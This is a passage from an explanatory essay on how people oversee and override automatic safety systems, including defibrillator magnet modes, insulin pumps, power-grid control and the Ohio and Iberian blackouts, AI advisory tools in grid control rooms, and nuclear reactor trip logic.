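Remote follow-up helps clinics notice problems sooner. A monitor in the patient's home collects recordings from the implant and sends them to the clinic, where staff can look for inappropriate shocks, a damaged lead or a weak battery. These monitors generally can't change how the implant treats the heart, so the patient still has to visit the clinic to have its settings changed.

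According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for medical-device regulation, this kind of oversight is more effective than real-time control when a device must act too fast or too precisely for a person to step in. The oversight is continuous, with periodic reviews of how the device has performed in individual patients and in groups. The chapter's example is a robot for eye surgery, but MADIT-RIT also fits the description well. No doctor watching a single patient could have seen that a longer delay saves lives, because the difference only appears across hundreds of people.

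A defibrillator may shock a dying person repeatedly to correct a rhythm that is part of dying. A doctor can use the device's programmer to turn off the shocks and leave the pacing on, but the decision should be the patient's. Medical guidelines in the United States and Europe allow the patient, or a representative if the patient can no longer decide, to ask for this, and treat it as stopping an unwanted treatment. Turning off the shocks doesn't itself end the patient's life, and makes a difference only if a dangerous rhythm occurs. Turning off the pacing of someone who depends on it could cause death within minutes, so doctors tend to find that request much harder.

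### The magnet

Sometimes there is no time to find a programmer or someone who can use it. For such cases, most of these implants respond to a strong magnet that a nurse or doctor holds or tapes over them. The response depends on the device:

- A **pacemaker** typically paces at a fixed rate, whatever the heart is doing.
- A **defibrillator** typically withholds shocks and antitachycardia pacing, but goes on pacing a slow heart as before.

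These two responses make sense given what can go wrong during surgery. Surgeons often cut and seal tissue with an electric current, which the implant can register as heartbeats. A pacemaker then withholds its pulses, as it would if the heart were beating on its own, and the heart of a patient who depends on pacing may stop. A defibrillator registers a very fast rhythm and may give a shock the patient doesn't need, perhaps making the body jerk while the surgeon is cutting.

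In both cases the fault is in the sensing, so the magnet stops the device from responding to what it senses and leaves the life-supporting part running. A switch that turned everything off would prevent the wrong shock but could leave the patient without a heartbeat. The risk of interference also depends on how close the operation is to the implant. Özkartal and colleagues cite a study in which interference occurred in 47% of operations within 15 centimetres of the implant, in 7% of those on the abdomen or pelvis, and in none of those on the lower abdomen or legs.

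Surgeons can reduce the danger without touching the implant. A defibrillator takes more than five to ten seconds to detect a rhythm and treat it, so Özkartal and colleagues recommend bursts of current shorter than five seconds, with pauses of more than five seconds between them. Each burst then ends before the device can respond.

A magnet only partly overrides a defibrillator. The device still senses the heart when it paces, so electrical noise can suppress the pacing. For patients who depend on pacing, the 2024 American guideline therefore calls for reprogramming the defibrillator before surgery near the implant, to turn fixed-rate pacing on and the treatment of fast rhythms off. For other defibrillator patients, a magnet is enough under the guideline.

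Fixed-rate pacing has its own risk. If the heart is also beating naturally, a pulse can land in the short phase after a beat when the muscle is vulnerable, and in very rare cases this starts a dangerous rhythm. It is reasonable to accept that risk during an operation, but it is hard to justify in everyday life.

### How the magnet fails

Unlike an emergency stop button, the magnet normally works only while it is in place, and the implant soon returns to its usual settings after the magnet is removed. This suits a defibrillator, because a patient could die weeks later if someone forgot to turn the device back on.

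Some models have an optional setting that works more like the button, which stays down until somebody resets it. *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* describes a feature in certain Boston Scientific defibrillators that, if a doctor turns it on, keeps the treatment of fast rhythms off after the magnet is removed. Magnets in phones and their accessories can also trigger the magnet response, so with this setting on, a phone in a breast pocket might leave the patient unprotected without anyone intending to intervene.

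Accidents also happen in hospitals. Surgical staff use magnetic drapes to keep metal instruments from sliding off the patient, and often place them on the chest, directly over the implant. *Interference between surgical magnetic drapes and pacemakers* mentions a report in which such a drape led to a racing heart and a cardiac arrest. Because anyone with a magnet can operate the control without a code, people can do so unknowingly.

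The opposite failure, in which someone applies the magnet on purpose and nothing happens, may be harder to foresee. Medtronic's leadless pacemaker, which sits inside the heart, doesn't respond to magnets. Doctors can switch off the magnet response in several other models. Biotronik pacemakers, in their standard setting, pace at a fixed rate for only ten beats and then return to normal. Özkartal and colleagues therefore suggest holding the magnet in place for 30 seconds before surgery to see whether the fixed rate lasts.

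*When the All-Purpose Tool Fails* (Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues, 2025) reports a timing fault that neither the makers nor other researchers appear to have described before. The researchers connected 15 defibrillators and eight pacemakers to a heart simulator, checked each device with its programmer and then applied a magnet. The seven Biotronik defibrillators took five to seven minutes to respond, depending on the model, and kept treating the simulated fibrillation in the meantime. Removing the magnet and putting it back made no difference. The eight defibrillators from the other four makers responded at once. Medtronic's two pacemakers took a minute and a half to respond.

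A technician's check of a patient's defibrillator just before an operation is sensible, but it could disable the magnet for the first few minutes, when the surgeon may already be using an electric knife. The tests took place on a bench, and Kreimer and colleagues think the differences may matter little in routine care. They don't know the cause but suggest it might be a deliberate protection against accidental exposure to magnets.

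The Biotronik defibrillators also started treating fast rhythms again after eight hours under the magnet. This is a sound safeguard against a forgotten magnet, much like Herrmann's timer for a lorry's emergency brake, but it is bad for a patient dying at home. A family that has taped a magnet over the device on a nurse's advice may expect the magnet to work all night, and then see the patient receive a shock in the morning. Kreimer and colleagues consider it most reliable to have someone switch off the shocks with a programmer within those eight hours.

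Staff can use sound to check whether the override is working. Boston Scientific's defibrillators can beep for as long as the magnet is in place, while Medtronic's sound a tone only for a limited time. If the magnet slips halfway through a long operation, staff can tell because the Boston Scientific device stops beeping, but a Medtronic device would be silent whether or not the magnet had slipped.

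### Insulin pumps, where people have time

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too much can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness within an hour or so. Too little over several hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood.

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, software compares the reading and its trend with a target, and a pump adjusts the dose. The next reading shows the effect, which closes the loop. But insulin from a pump takes 15 minutes or more to start working and continues for several hours. The software therefore has to track delivered insulin that hasn't yet acted, or it would keep adding doses in response to a high reading until glucose fell dangerously low.

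Suppose a user's glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. It will reach 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 25 minutes. The system sounds an alarm. The user takes five minutes to notice it, one to check the reading and two to find some juice, and the sugar takes another 15 to work. The total is 23 minutes, so the sugar works two minutes before the user's glucose would have reached 70.

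If the user is asleep, those five minutes can become an hour, so the pump also reduces or suspends the insulin by itself. But suspending insulin doesn't remove what is already in the body, and a pump that holds only insulin can't raise blood sugar. The user can, so keeping them in the loop adds a second, faster remedy as well as a check on the software.

The user can also suspend the pump or return to controlling it by hand. The main difference from a pacemaker is that a pump can safely stop for a short time. Someone who suspends insulin before a swim and forgets to resume it may be seriously ill by the next day, so pumps remind the user that delivery has stopped.

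When the sensor fails, the system can't calculate how much insulin the person needs. After an alarm, and usually some minutes of trying to regain the signal, it switches to a steady background dose that the user and doctor set beforehand, rather than shutting off. This dose won't cover a meal, but it keeps most people reasonably safe until they replace the sensor or take over.

One of the pivotal trials, the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial of 2019, compared an automated system with a pump and sensor that were not linked by software. It randomly assigned two thirds of its 168 participants, all with type 1 diabetes, to the automated system for six months. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either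 group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis.

Users of that system still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, because food can raise blood sugar faster than insulin lowers it. Researchers have since tested systems that don't require users to enter meals. In a British trial from 2023, 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes used a fully automatic system for eight weeks and an ordinary pump with a sensor for another eight. Their glucose was in range about half the time with the automatic system and a little over a third of the time without it. In a trial of the same length in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body often still makes some insulin, the gain was larger, from about a third of the time to two thirds.

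These gains are large, but the trials were small and short, and the participants' blood glucose was poorly controlled at the start. They were also in range half the time, well below the 71% that users who announced their meals achieved in 2019, although the groups were too different for a fair comparison. Taking a few seconds to announce a meal may still be worthwhile for people who can count carbohydrates reliably, but a system that doesn't need this seems clearly better for those who often forget.

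### What the US regulator asks of such devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives recommendations for designing devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. Its examples include automated insulin delivery, ventilators that change the oxygen level and machines that control anaesthesia. Parts of it may also apply to pacemakers, but implants raise further issues, such as long-term use. Makers may meet the underlying law in other ways.

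Once a device has detected a fault and switched to its fallback, nothing should hinder the user from safely taking over the treatment. If the fallback relies on the user doing something, the maker should consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and compare the time the user needs with the time available before the situation becomes hazardous.

Under the guidance, if the instructions tell users to recognise a danger and step in, the maker should also provide test results showing that people can do so well enough for the device to depend on it. Many of the overrides in this history would have benefited from such testing, including the magnet. Hospital staff relied on it for years before Kreimer and colleagues found that some devices don't respond to it straight after a check.

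FDA illustrates a fallback with a drug-delivery device whose sensor disconnects. The device may switch to a preset dose, as an insulin pump does, while it alerts the user. A nurse who takes over also needs to know why the device switched modes, how much of the drug the patient has received and how the patient's vital signs have changed. When the nurse hands back control, the device should prompt the nurse to enter any doses given in the meantime. Otherwise it might add a full dose to one that is already working.

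The guidance warns that users may trust the automation too much, watch it less and lose the skill to do the job themselves. It suggests that trainees practise with automation that fails and alarms that don't sound, so that they experience these failures before a patient is at risk.

A device that works well can also hide the need to intervene. Suppose a ventilator raises the oxygen supply as a patient's lungs get worse. Blood oxygen stays normal, so no alarm alerts the nurse until the ventilator reaches its maximum and blood oxygen suddenly falls. A nurse adjusting the supply by hand would have noticed having to raise it repeatedly. FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, and warn the user when it has run at its limit for longer than expected.

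## Automatic control of power stations and the electricity grid

Most power stations are fail-safe, meaning that they are safe when they stop. If a wind farm shuts down, other plants can replace its output. The grid that connects them has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working when something fails, because trains, phones and water pumps soon stop if the whole grid shuts down.

Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current shows how closely the two match. In Europe the normal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and the large generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy is drawn from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

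Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 10% of its generation, and its spinning machines hold enough energy to supply the full load for five seconds. The frequency then starts to fall at 0.5 Hz a second (50 × 0.10 / (2 × 5)). Many power stations disconnect at around 47.5 Hz to protect their turbines, so if nothing responded, the grid would collapse in about five seconds. An operator might have time to notice the alarm, but not to act on it.

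### From a tenth of a second to several hours

The grid's fastest control is the *protective relay*, which disconnects faulty equipment. One common type divides the voltage at its end of a power line by the current. In a short circuit, the voltage drops and the current rises sharply, so the ratio falls and the relay signals a circuit breaker to open. The relay and breaker together take about a tenth of a second. A needless disconnection usually does little harm, because grid operators run the system so that it can survive the loss of any single line or plant. A person can also switch the line back on later.

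A *governor* responds over a few seconds. It adjusts the flow of steam, gas or water into a turbine when the frequency changes, and its *droop* sets how strongly it does so. With a droop of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency would take the turbine from no output to full output. For smaller changes,

change in output / rated output = −(change in frequency / normal frequency) / droop.

On a 50 Hz system, a fall of 0.1 Hz is a fall of 0.2%. Dividing 0.2% by 0.05 gives 4%, so a 200 MW turbine raises its output by 8 MW. A turbine at full output can't do this, so some plants have to hold capacity in reserve.

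Droop lets thousands of turbines share the work without communicating. If engineers set every governor to restore exactly 50 Hz, a tiny difference between two governors' measurements could make one turbine raise its output while the other lowered its own. With droop, however, governors only halt the fall and leave the frequency slightly low.

*Automatic generation control* brings it back over the next few minutes. A computer in each control area, often a whole country, sends new targets to selected plants every few seconds. To find out how much its own area should contribute, it calculates the *area control error*:

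error = (actual exports − planned exports) + K × (actual frequency − normal frequency).

K is the area's response, in megawatts, to a frequency change of 1 Hz. Suppose area A loses a 500 MW plant and the frequency settles 0.025 Hz too low. If A has a K of 1,000, its own governors supply 25 MW and the other 475 MW come from its neighbours. A's error is −475 − 25, or −500 MW, which equals the generation it lost. Area B, with a K of 2,000, is exporting 50 MW more than planned, so its error is 50 − 50, or zero. A's computer therefore calls for 500 MW of extra generation, and B's calls for none.

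If the frequency keeps falling, *load shedding* cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their power. It is a last resort, but once triggered, it acts almost as fast as a protective relay. In continental Europe, relays in substations begin disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, and by 48 Hz they should have disconnected nearly half the demand. In the earlier example of a grid that lost 10% of its generation, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in two seconds. Nobody could decide in that time which districts should lose power, so grid companies draw up the list beforehand.

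People do the work that takes minutes or hours. They reschedule plants when a forecast is wrong, take lines out of service for repair and, after a blackout, restore the grid section by section.

### Power stations with nobody inside

Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and small gas plants run with nobody on site, and few people object. Engineers understand the physics well enough to say in advance which speeds, temperatures and pressures are dangerous, and they set the machine to stop when it reaches one of them. Stopping is usually safe. When a wind turbine loses its grid connection, stored energy turns the blades edge-on to the wind and the rotor slows down. A gas turbine shuts its fuel valve, although a backup pump has to keep oil flowing to the bearings while the shaft coasts. (A nuclear reactor is a harder case, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown.)

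Grid operators in continental Europe jointly hold enough fast reserve to replace 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, so customers rarely notice when a 50 MW hydro station trips at night. A control centre can restart the station remotely, change its output or send a technician. One operator may supervise dozens of plants, which is acceptable because the protection in each plant works without the operator.

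The water held back by a hydro station can also do harm, even when the turbines are stopped. In December 2005, pumps at the remotely controlled Taum Sauk station in Missouri overfilled a hilltop reservoir. The pipes holding the level sensors had come loose, so the readings were too low, and workers had mounted the backup sensors too high to stop the pumps in time. The embankment gave way, and more than four billion litres of water rushed down the hillside and swept away a family of five, who all survived. Stopping the pumps would have been safe, but neither the automatic controls nor the distant operators had a correct reading to act on.

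The argument from reserves has a weakness too. It assumes that plants fail one at a time, and in Spain in 2025 they didn't.

### Ohio, 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, operators in northern Ohio had more than an hour to prevent a blackout but didn't know they needed to. About 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power.

FirstEnergy, the local electricity company, relied on an alarm program that, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visual and audible alerts about events on their system. The program stopped working at 14:14. Engineers later traced the fault to two parts of the software changing the same data at the same time, which sent the alarm process into an endless loop. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the system containing the bug was compiled from four million lines of code.

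When FirstEnergy's alarm program crashed, the operators got no warning that the alarms had stopped, so they saw just what they would have seen if there were no problems to report. An emergency stop circuit, by contrast, trips when one of its wires breaks.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. People at neighbouring companies and power stations phoned to report odd readings, but the operators had no matching alarms and largely discounted the calls. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed. They restarted them but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked again. The operators did not realise until about 15:42 that something was seriously wrong with their computers.

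The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn them. But its computer model of the grid was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off the automatic updates to fix a problem and then gone to lunch without switching them back on. A timer like the one Herrmann proposes for lorry brakes might well have helped.

FirstEnergy still had an effective override. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand. The operators didn't do this, which would have required them to black out much of a city deliberately when they had only just begun to piece together what was happening on the grid.

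At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although the line had no short circuit. Its current was so high and its voltage so low that the ratio of voltage to current fell into the range that normally indicates a distant fault. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* explains that the disconnection cut the high-voltage path from eastern into northern Ohio and immediately overloaded lines in neighbouring areas. Relays then disconnected those lines too, and within about seven minutes most of the affected region had lost power. Once Sammis–Star was disconnected, people had almost no chance of stopping the blackout.

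In the NRC method's terms, the operators failed at detection and understanding, not for lack of time. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, objected to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That seems fair, since people should have trimmed the trees and told the operators about the servers. But people will forget such things again, so the machine is also worth fixing. A later NERC standard requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails.

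The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) recommended, above all, mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Until then, companies had followed NERC's rules voluntarily. Congress provided for mandatory rules in 2005.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: the last 22 seconds

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was almost the reverse of the one in Ohio. The operators knew that the grid was behaving oddly and had been working on the problem all morning, but the collapse happened much too fast for them to intervene.

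It began with a problem of voltage, not frequency. Voltage varies from place to place on a grid and depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called *shunt reactors* (unrelated to nuclear reactors) can absorb reactive power.

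From 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22, power and voltage on the Spanish grid swung rhythmically. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded and so pushed the voltage up. The final report by a panel of 49 European experts gives the sequence that followed, which Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises:

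- **12:32:00** Voltages start to rise at many points. Over the next minute, large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by about 200 MW.
- **12:32:57** A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- **12:33:16** Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW.
- **12:33:17 to 12:33:18** Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW.
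- **12:33:19** Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21** The alternating-current lines to France disconnect.
- **12:33:24** The direct-current line to France, the last remaining link, stops too, and the grid collapses.

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and set off the next. The grid lost synchronism 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a passage of the panel's report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count this one, even though the high voltage brought down the grids of both Spain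 and Portugal.

The plants' own protection was doing its normal job of disconnecting equipment before high voltage damages it. Disconnecting is safe for a single plant, but the grid needed the plants to stay on. The panel found that some had disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), which presents the panel's earlier factual findings, reports that the transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts (kV) when the transformer tripped. That is below the 420 kV limit normal in Europe, although the voltage on the plant's side of the equipment could be proportionally higher.

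Spain lost roughly 2,500 MW of power before 12:33:19, less than the 3,000 MW that Europe's shared reserves can replace. But those reserves don't lower the voltage.

### What was manual and what was automatic

Gouverneur lists the means that operators had of controlling voltage. Together with the findings of the final report, as set out in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), they look like this:

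| Means of control | Operation | On 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Manual | About 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest |
| Switching lines in or out | Manual | Reconnecting lines damped the swings but raised the voltage |
| Transformer settings | Manual | Too slow for a rise that took seconds |
| Large conventional power stations | Automatic | Several absorbed less reactive power than they should have |
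| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, in fixed proportion to output | They absorbed less as their output fell, whatever the voltage |

Direct-current converter stations and special electronic devices can also control voltage automatically, but Spain had few of the latter.

Spanish regulations at the time made matters worse by requiring wind and solar plants to keep their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 units if it cut its output to 50 MW because the market price had dropped, even if the voltage was already too high.

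Automatic load shedding also worked as designed, but it couldn't help because it was designed for a shortage of power, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. When the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers leaves the lines even more lightly loaded, which can raise the voltage further. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that load shedding tends to speed up such a collapse.

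People disagree about who was most at fault. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that such equipment can't make up for power stations that fail to adjust their reactive power as the rules require. EPRI puts more weight on how the grid was run. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, including six in three hours on one reactor. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of Spain's power stations, paid for EPRI's review, so neither side is neutral. The expert panel's findings support much of both accounts. Some power stations underperformed, and a lot of reactor capacity went unused because a person had to connect it.

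EPRI points out that frequent switching can make a grid's safety checks out of date. The software that checks whether a grid could survive its next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. At one point, Spanish operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two other settings within ten minutes, so the grid was no longer in the state the software had last checked.

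There had been time to act earlier. A power station that should have helped control the voltage became unavailable the evening before, and after a security check the next morning Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it for the rest of the day. EPRI also reviewed recordings, supplied by Endesa, in which operators discussed a shortage of such plants in the south and said the market's order of dispatch, which favours the cheapest plants, was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from that order. If they thought they weren't, they had hours to act and usable evidence, but lacked the authority to intervene.

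### What the panel recommended

The panel wants grid operators to automate their shunt reactors because manual switching was too slow. EPRI notes that France has already automated about half of its comparable equipment, and that in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. Badly tuned devices can switch too often or overcorrect the voltage, so engineers have to coordinate them carefully.

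Its other recommendations would mostly improve the settings of the automatic controls and give them a wider margin. Generators, including wind and solar plants, should respond to the voltage itself wherever possible. Spain should keep its high-voltage grid between 380 and 420 kV. It had allowed up to 435 kV, but some plants could disconnect above that same level, which left no margin. Grid operators should check plants' protection settings, small solar installations should stay connected during brief voltage spikes, and emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. The recommendations are voluntary. According to Strategic Energy, Spain had already changed one rule in June 2025 to let renewable plants contribute to voltage control.

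More inertia from spinning machinery would not have been enough. In the panel's simulations, the Spanish and Portuguese grids still lost synchronisation with the rest of Europe's. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

Restoring supply was slow and relied largely on people. Engineers started some power stations without outside power, built small islands of supply around them and joined these together, while also drawing power from France and Morocco. Several islands collapsed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, partly because operators couldn't control the solar plants that came back on. Some voice links to power stations and local grid companies also failed. Portugal had restored its grid by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00. The panel wants key sites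 to be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without public networks, and wants realistic restart tests every three years.

### AI in the control room

Control room operators on large grids mostly use AI for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is testing more ambitious tools with Amazon. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, these tools combine machine learning with built-in knowledge of physics, because language models alone sometimes make things up. They might help an operator choose which lines to switch off during a wildfire, and the researchers want them to support human oversight without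 giving people more information than they can handle.

AI may be most useful before anything goes wrong. Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports a speech by Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who said that a grid may face billions of plausible scenarios and that operators examine only a handful. His models learn from grid data instead of solving the physics each time, and he reports speedups of up to a thousandfold for some studies. A tool that fast might have shown the Spanish operators how their switching was affecting the voltage, but it would not have helped after 12:32:57 if a person still had to read its advice and act on it.

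Some AI does act by itself, mainly outside the control room. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that isolates faults on lines, adjusts the heating in large buildings and delays washing machines until demand is lower. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the heating software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. If the software fails in one building, the occupants are cold for a while and can presumably turn up the thermostat.

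When RAND researchers simulated a grid with several operators, the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected actions. This evidence comes only from a simulation, but the mechanism is plausible, and checking each AI system separately wouldn't reveal the problem. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, is also concerned that people who take less part in decisions may understand less about how AI's decisions affect the grid.

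The rules for letting AI act are still patchy. According to a commentary on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, but companies must still deal with any new risks it brings to systems that monitor or control the grid. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. Its first two principles are to understand AI and to consider its use (Wills, *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*). This advice is sensible, but it doesn't provide a test that a system can pass or fail. In the EU, AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply counts as high-risk and needs human oversight.

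Older rules give a better idea of the requirements an AI system might have to meet. North American grid operators have to be certified, and no software has been. Engineers have long built automatic schemes that, for example, cut a power station's output when a particular line overloads. Under NERC's rules, the owner has to submit such a scheme to the regional reliability coordinator for review before switching it on, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. Reviewers can assess these schemes because each has a short list of triggers and actions. They would find it much harder to know what they were approving if a learned system could choose among thousands of switching actions.

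Pressure to automate is still growing. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes NERC's concern about very large new electricity users, including data centres. Some have cut their consumption within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Only an automatic system can respond that quickly, but it needn't use AI. A voltage sensor and a well-chosen threshold would have been a good start for the Spanish reactors.

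## Shutting down a nuclear reactor automatically and by hand

A shutdown system can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in a few seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments, and their decay gives off 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown, about 1.5% an hour later and 0.4% after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power, that is roughly 200 MW at first and 12 MW the next day, enough to melt the fuel if nothing removes it. Engineers can therefore make the shutdown fail-safe, but the cooling has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

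### How a reactor trips

Engineers call an emergency shutdown a *trip* or a *scram*. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electric drives hold control rods above the core. The rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the path from instrument to rod in one widespread design:

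1. Instruments measure quantities such as pressure and temperature. If a reading passes a set limit, that instrument's channel sends a signal to two separate logic units, called trains.
2. Each train checks whether enough channels have signalled.
3. If they have, the train opens a circuit breaker in the power supply to the rod drives.

According to NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the rods then fall into the core. The fall takes two or three seconds. Either train can trip the reactor alone, and a power cut to the drives has the same effect as a trip. (In boiling-water reactors the rods enter from below, so stored pressure has to push them in.)

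Each protective function has two to four instruments, which the NRC manual describes as physically separated and electrically isolated from each other. This makes a fire or short circuit less likely to disable them all.

### Two votes out of four

If one channel could trip the reactor, a single faulty sensor would shut down the plant. A needless trip rarely endangers anyone, but it takes a large power station off the grid and makes the plant depend on its cooling after shutdown. Many reactors therefore trip only when at least two of four channels signal a trip. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter for operators, describes this arrangement.

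Suppose each channel has a probability *p* of 0.01 of failing to respond when it should, and the failures are independent. The reactor then fails to trip only if three or four channels fail:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.00000397, or about 4 in a million.

Suppose each channel also has a probability *q* of 0.01 of giving a false signal. A needless trip takes at least two of them:

6q²(1 − q)² + 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ = 0.00059, or about 6 in 10,000.

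The 4 and the 6 count the ways of picking three channels, or two, out of four. The same assumptions give these results for other arrangements:

| Channels needed for a trip | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 |
| Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
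| Two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

Two-of-four voting does well in both columns, though it isn't the best in either. It also makes maintenance easier, because technicians can take one channel out of service for testing while the other three vote two out of three.

Like the earlier estimate for an emergency stop's two circuits, the figure of 4 in a million is much too low if one cause can disable several channels. Suppose 5% of channel failures have a cause that all four share, such as a wrong calibration procedure. All four then fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, which is more than 100 times the original estimate. Adding a fifth channel with the same calibration wouldn't help, but using different kinds of sensor or a different technician might.

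### The breakers at Salem

Voting also doesn't help if the breakers don't open when the signal arrives. This happened twice at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, on 22 and 25 February 1983. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes both failures to improper maintenance, which had let the relays that should open the breakers wear excessively. Opening either of the two breakers would have been enough, but both had the same kind of worn part.

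Operators tripped the reactor by hand both times. On 22 February they did so at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. Three days later they tripped it about half a minute after the signal.

The manual trip worked because it also powered a second device in each breaker, the *shunt trip*. The worn relay was meant to be fail-safe, opening the breaker when it lost voltage, while the shunt trip needs electricity to work. The shunt trip worked when the relay did not, which is a good argument for having two devices that work differently. The NRC then required plants from two manufacturers to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. It had already alerted plants to closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

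### How the rules pair the operator with the machine

At Salem, the operators needed a way to start the protective action that the automatic system should have started. US guidance has called for a manual control like this since the 1970s. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of that guidance, sets out how automatic and manual control should work together.

Protection normally starts automatically, with manual controls as a backup. The operator must be able to start each protective action from the control room, such as tripping the reactor or sealing the containment building around it. The manual command must do everything the automatic one does, including starting supporting equipment and putting valves in the right position, so the operator doesn't have to remember the steps under stress.

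The manual and automatic shutdown routes should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final devices and whatever they operate. No single failure may block both routes. In a plant with digital protection, the manual controls should connect downstream of the computers' outputs, because four computers running the same program can all fail on the same bug, and a button whose signal passed through them might fail too.

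Once a protective action has begun, it should run to completion, whether a person or an automatic system started it. Suppose a leak lowers the pressure enough to start an emergency pump. The first water raises the pressure slightly above the limit. If the pump then stopped, the pressure would fall again because the leak would still be open. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, the original guide, already contained this rule.

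Interlocks that protect the equipment may still interrupt the sequence. An operator may also interrupt it when a procedure calls for this, for example after verifying that the system started by mistake.

### Thirty minutes without help

Some protective actions do not start automatically, so safety depends on a person starting them. Under the NRC draft, the operator should have time to analyse the problem and respond, "normally 30 minutes unless specifically justified".

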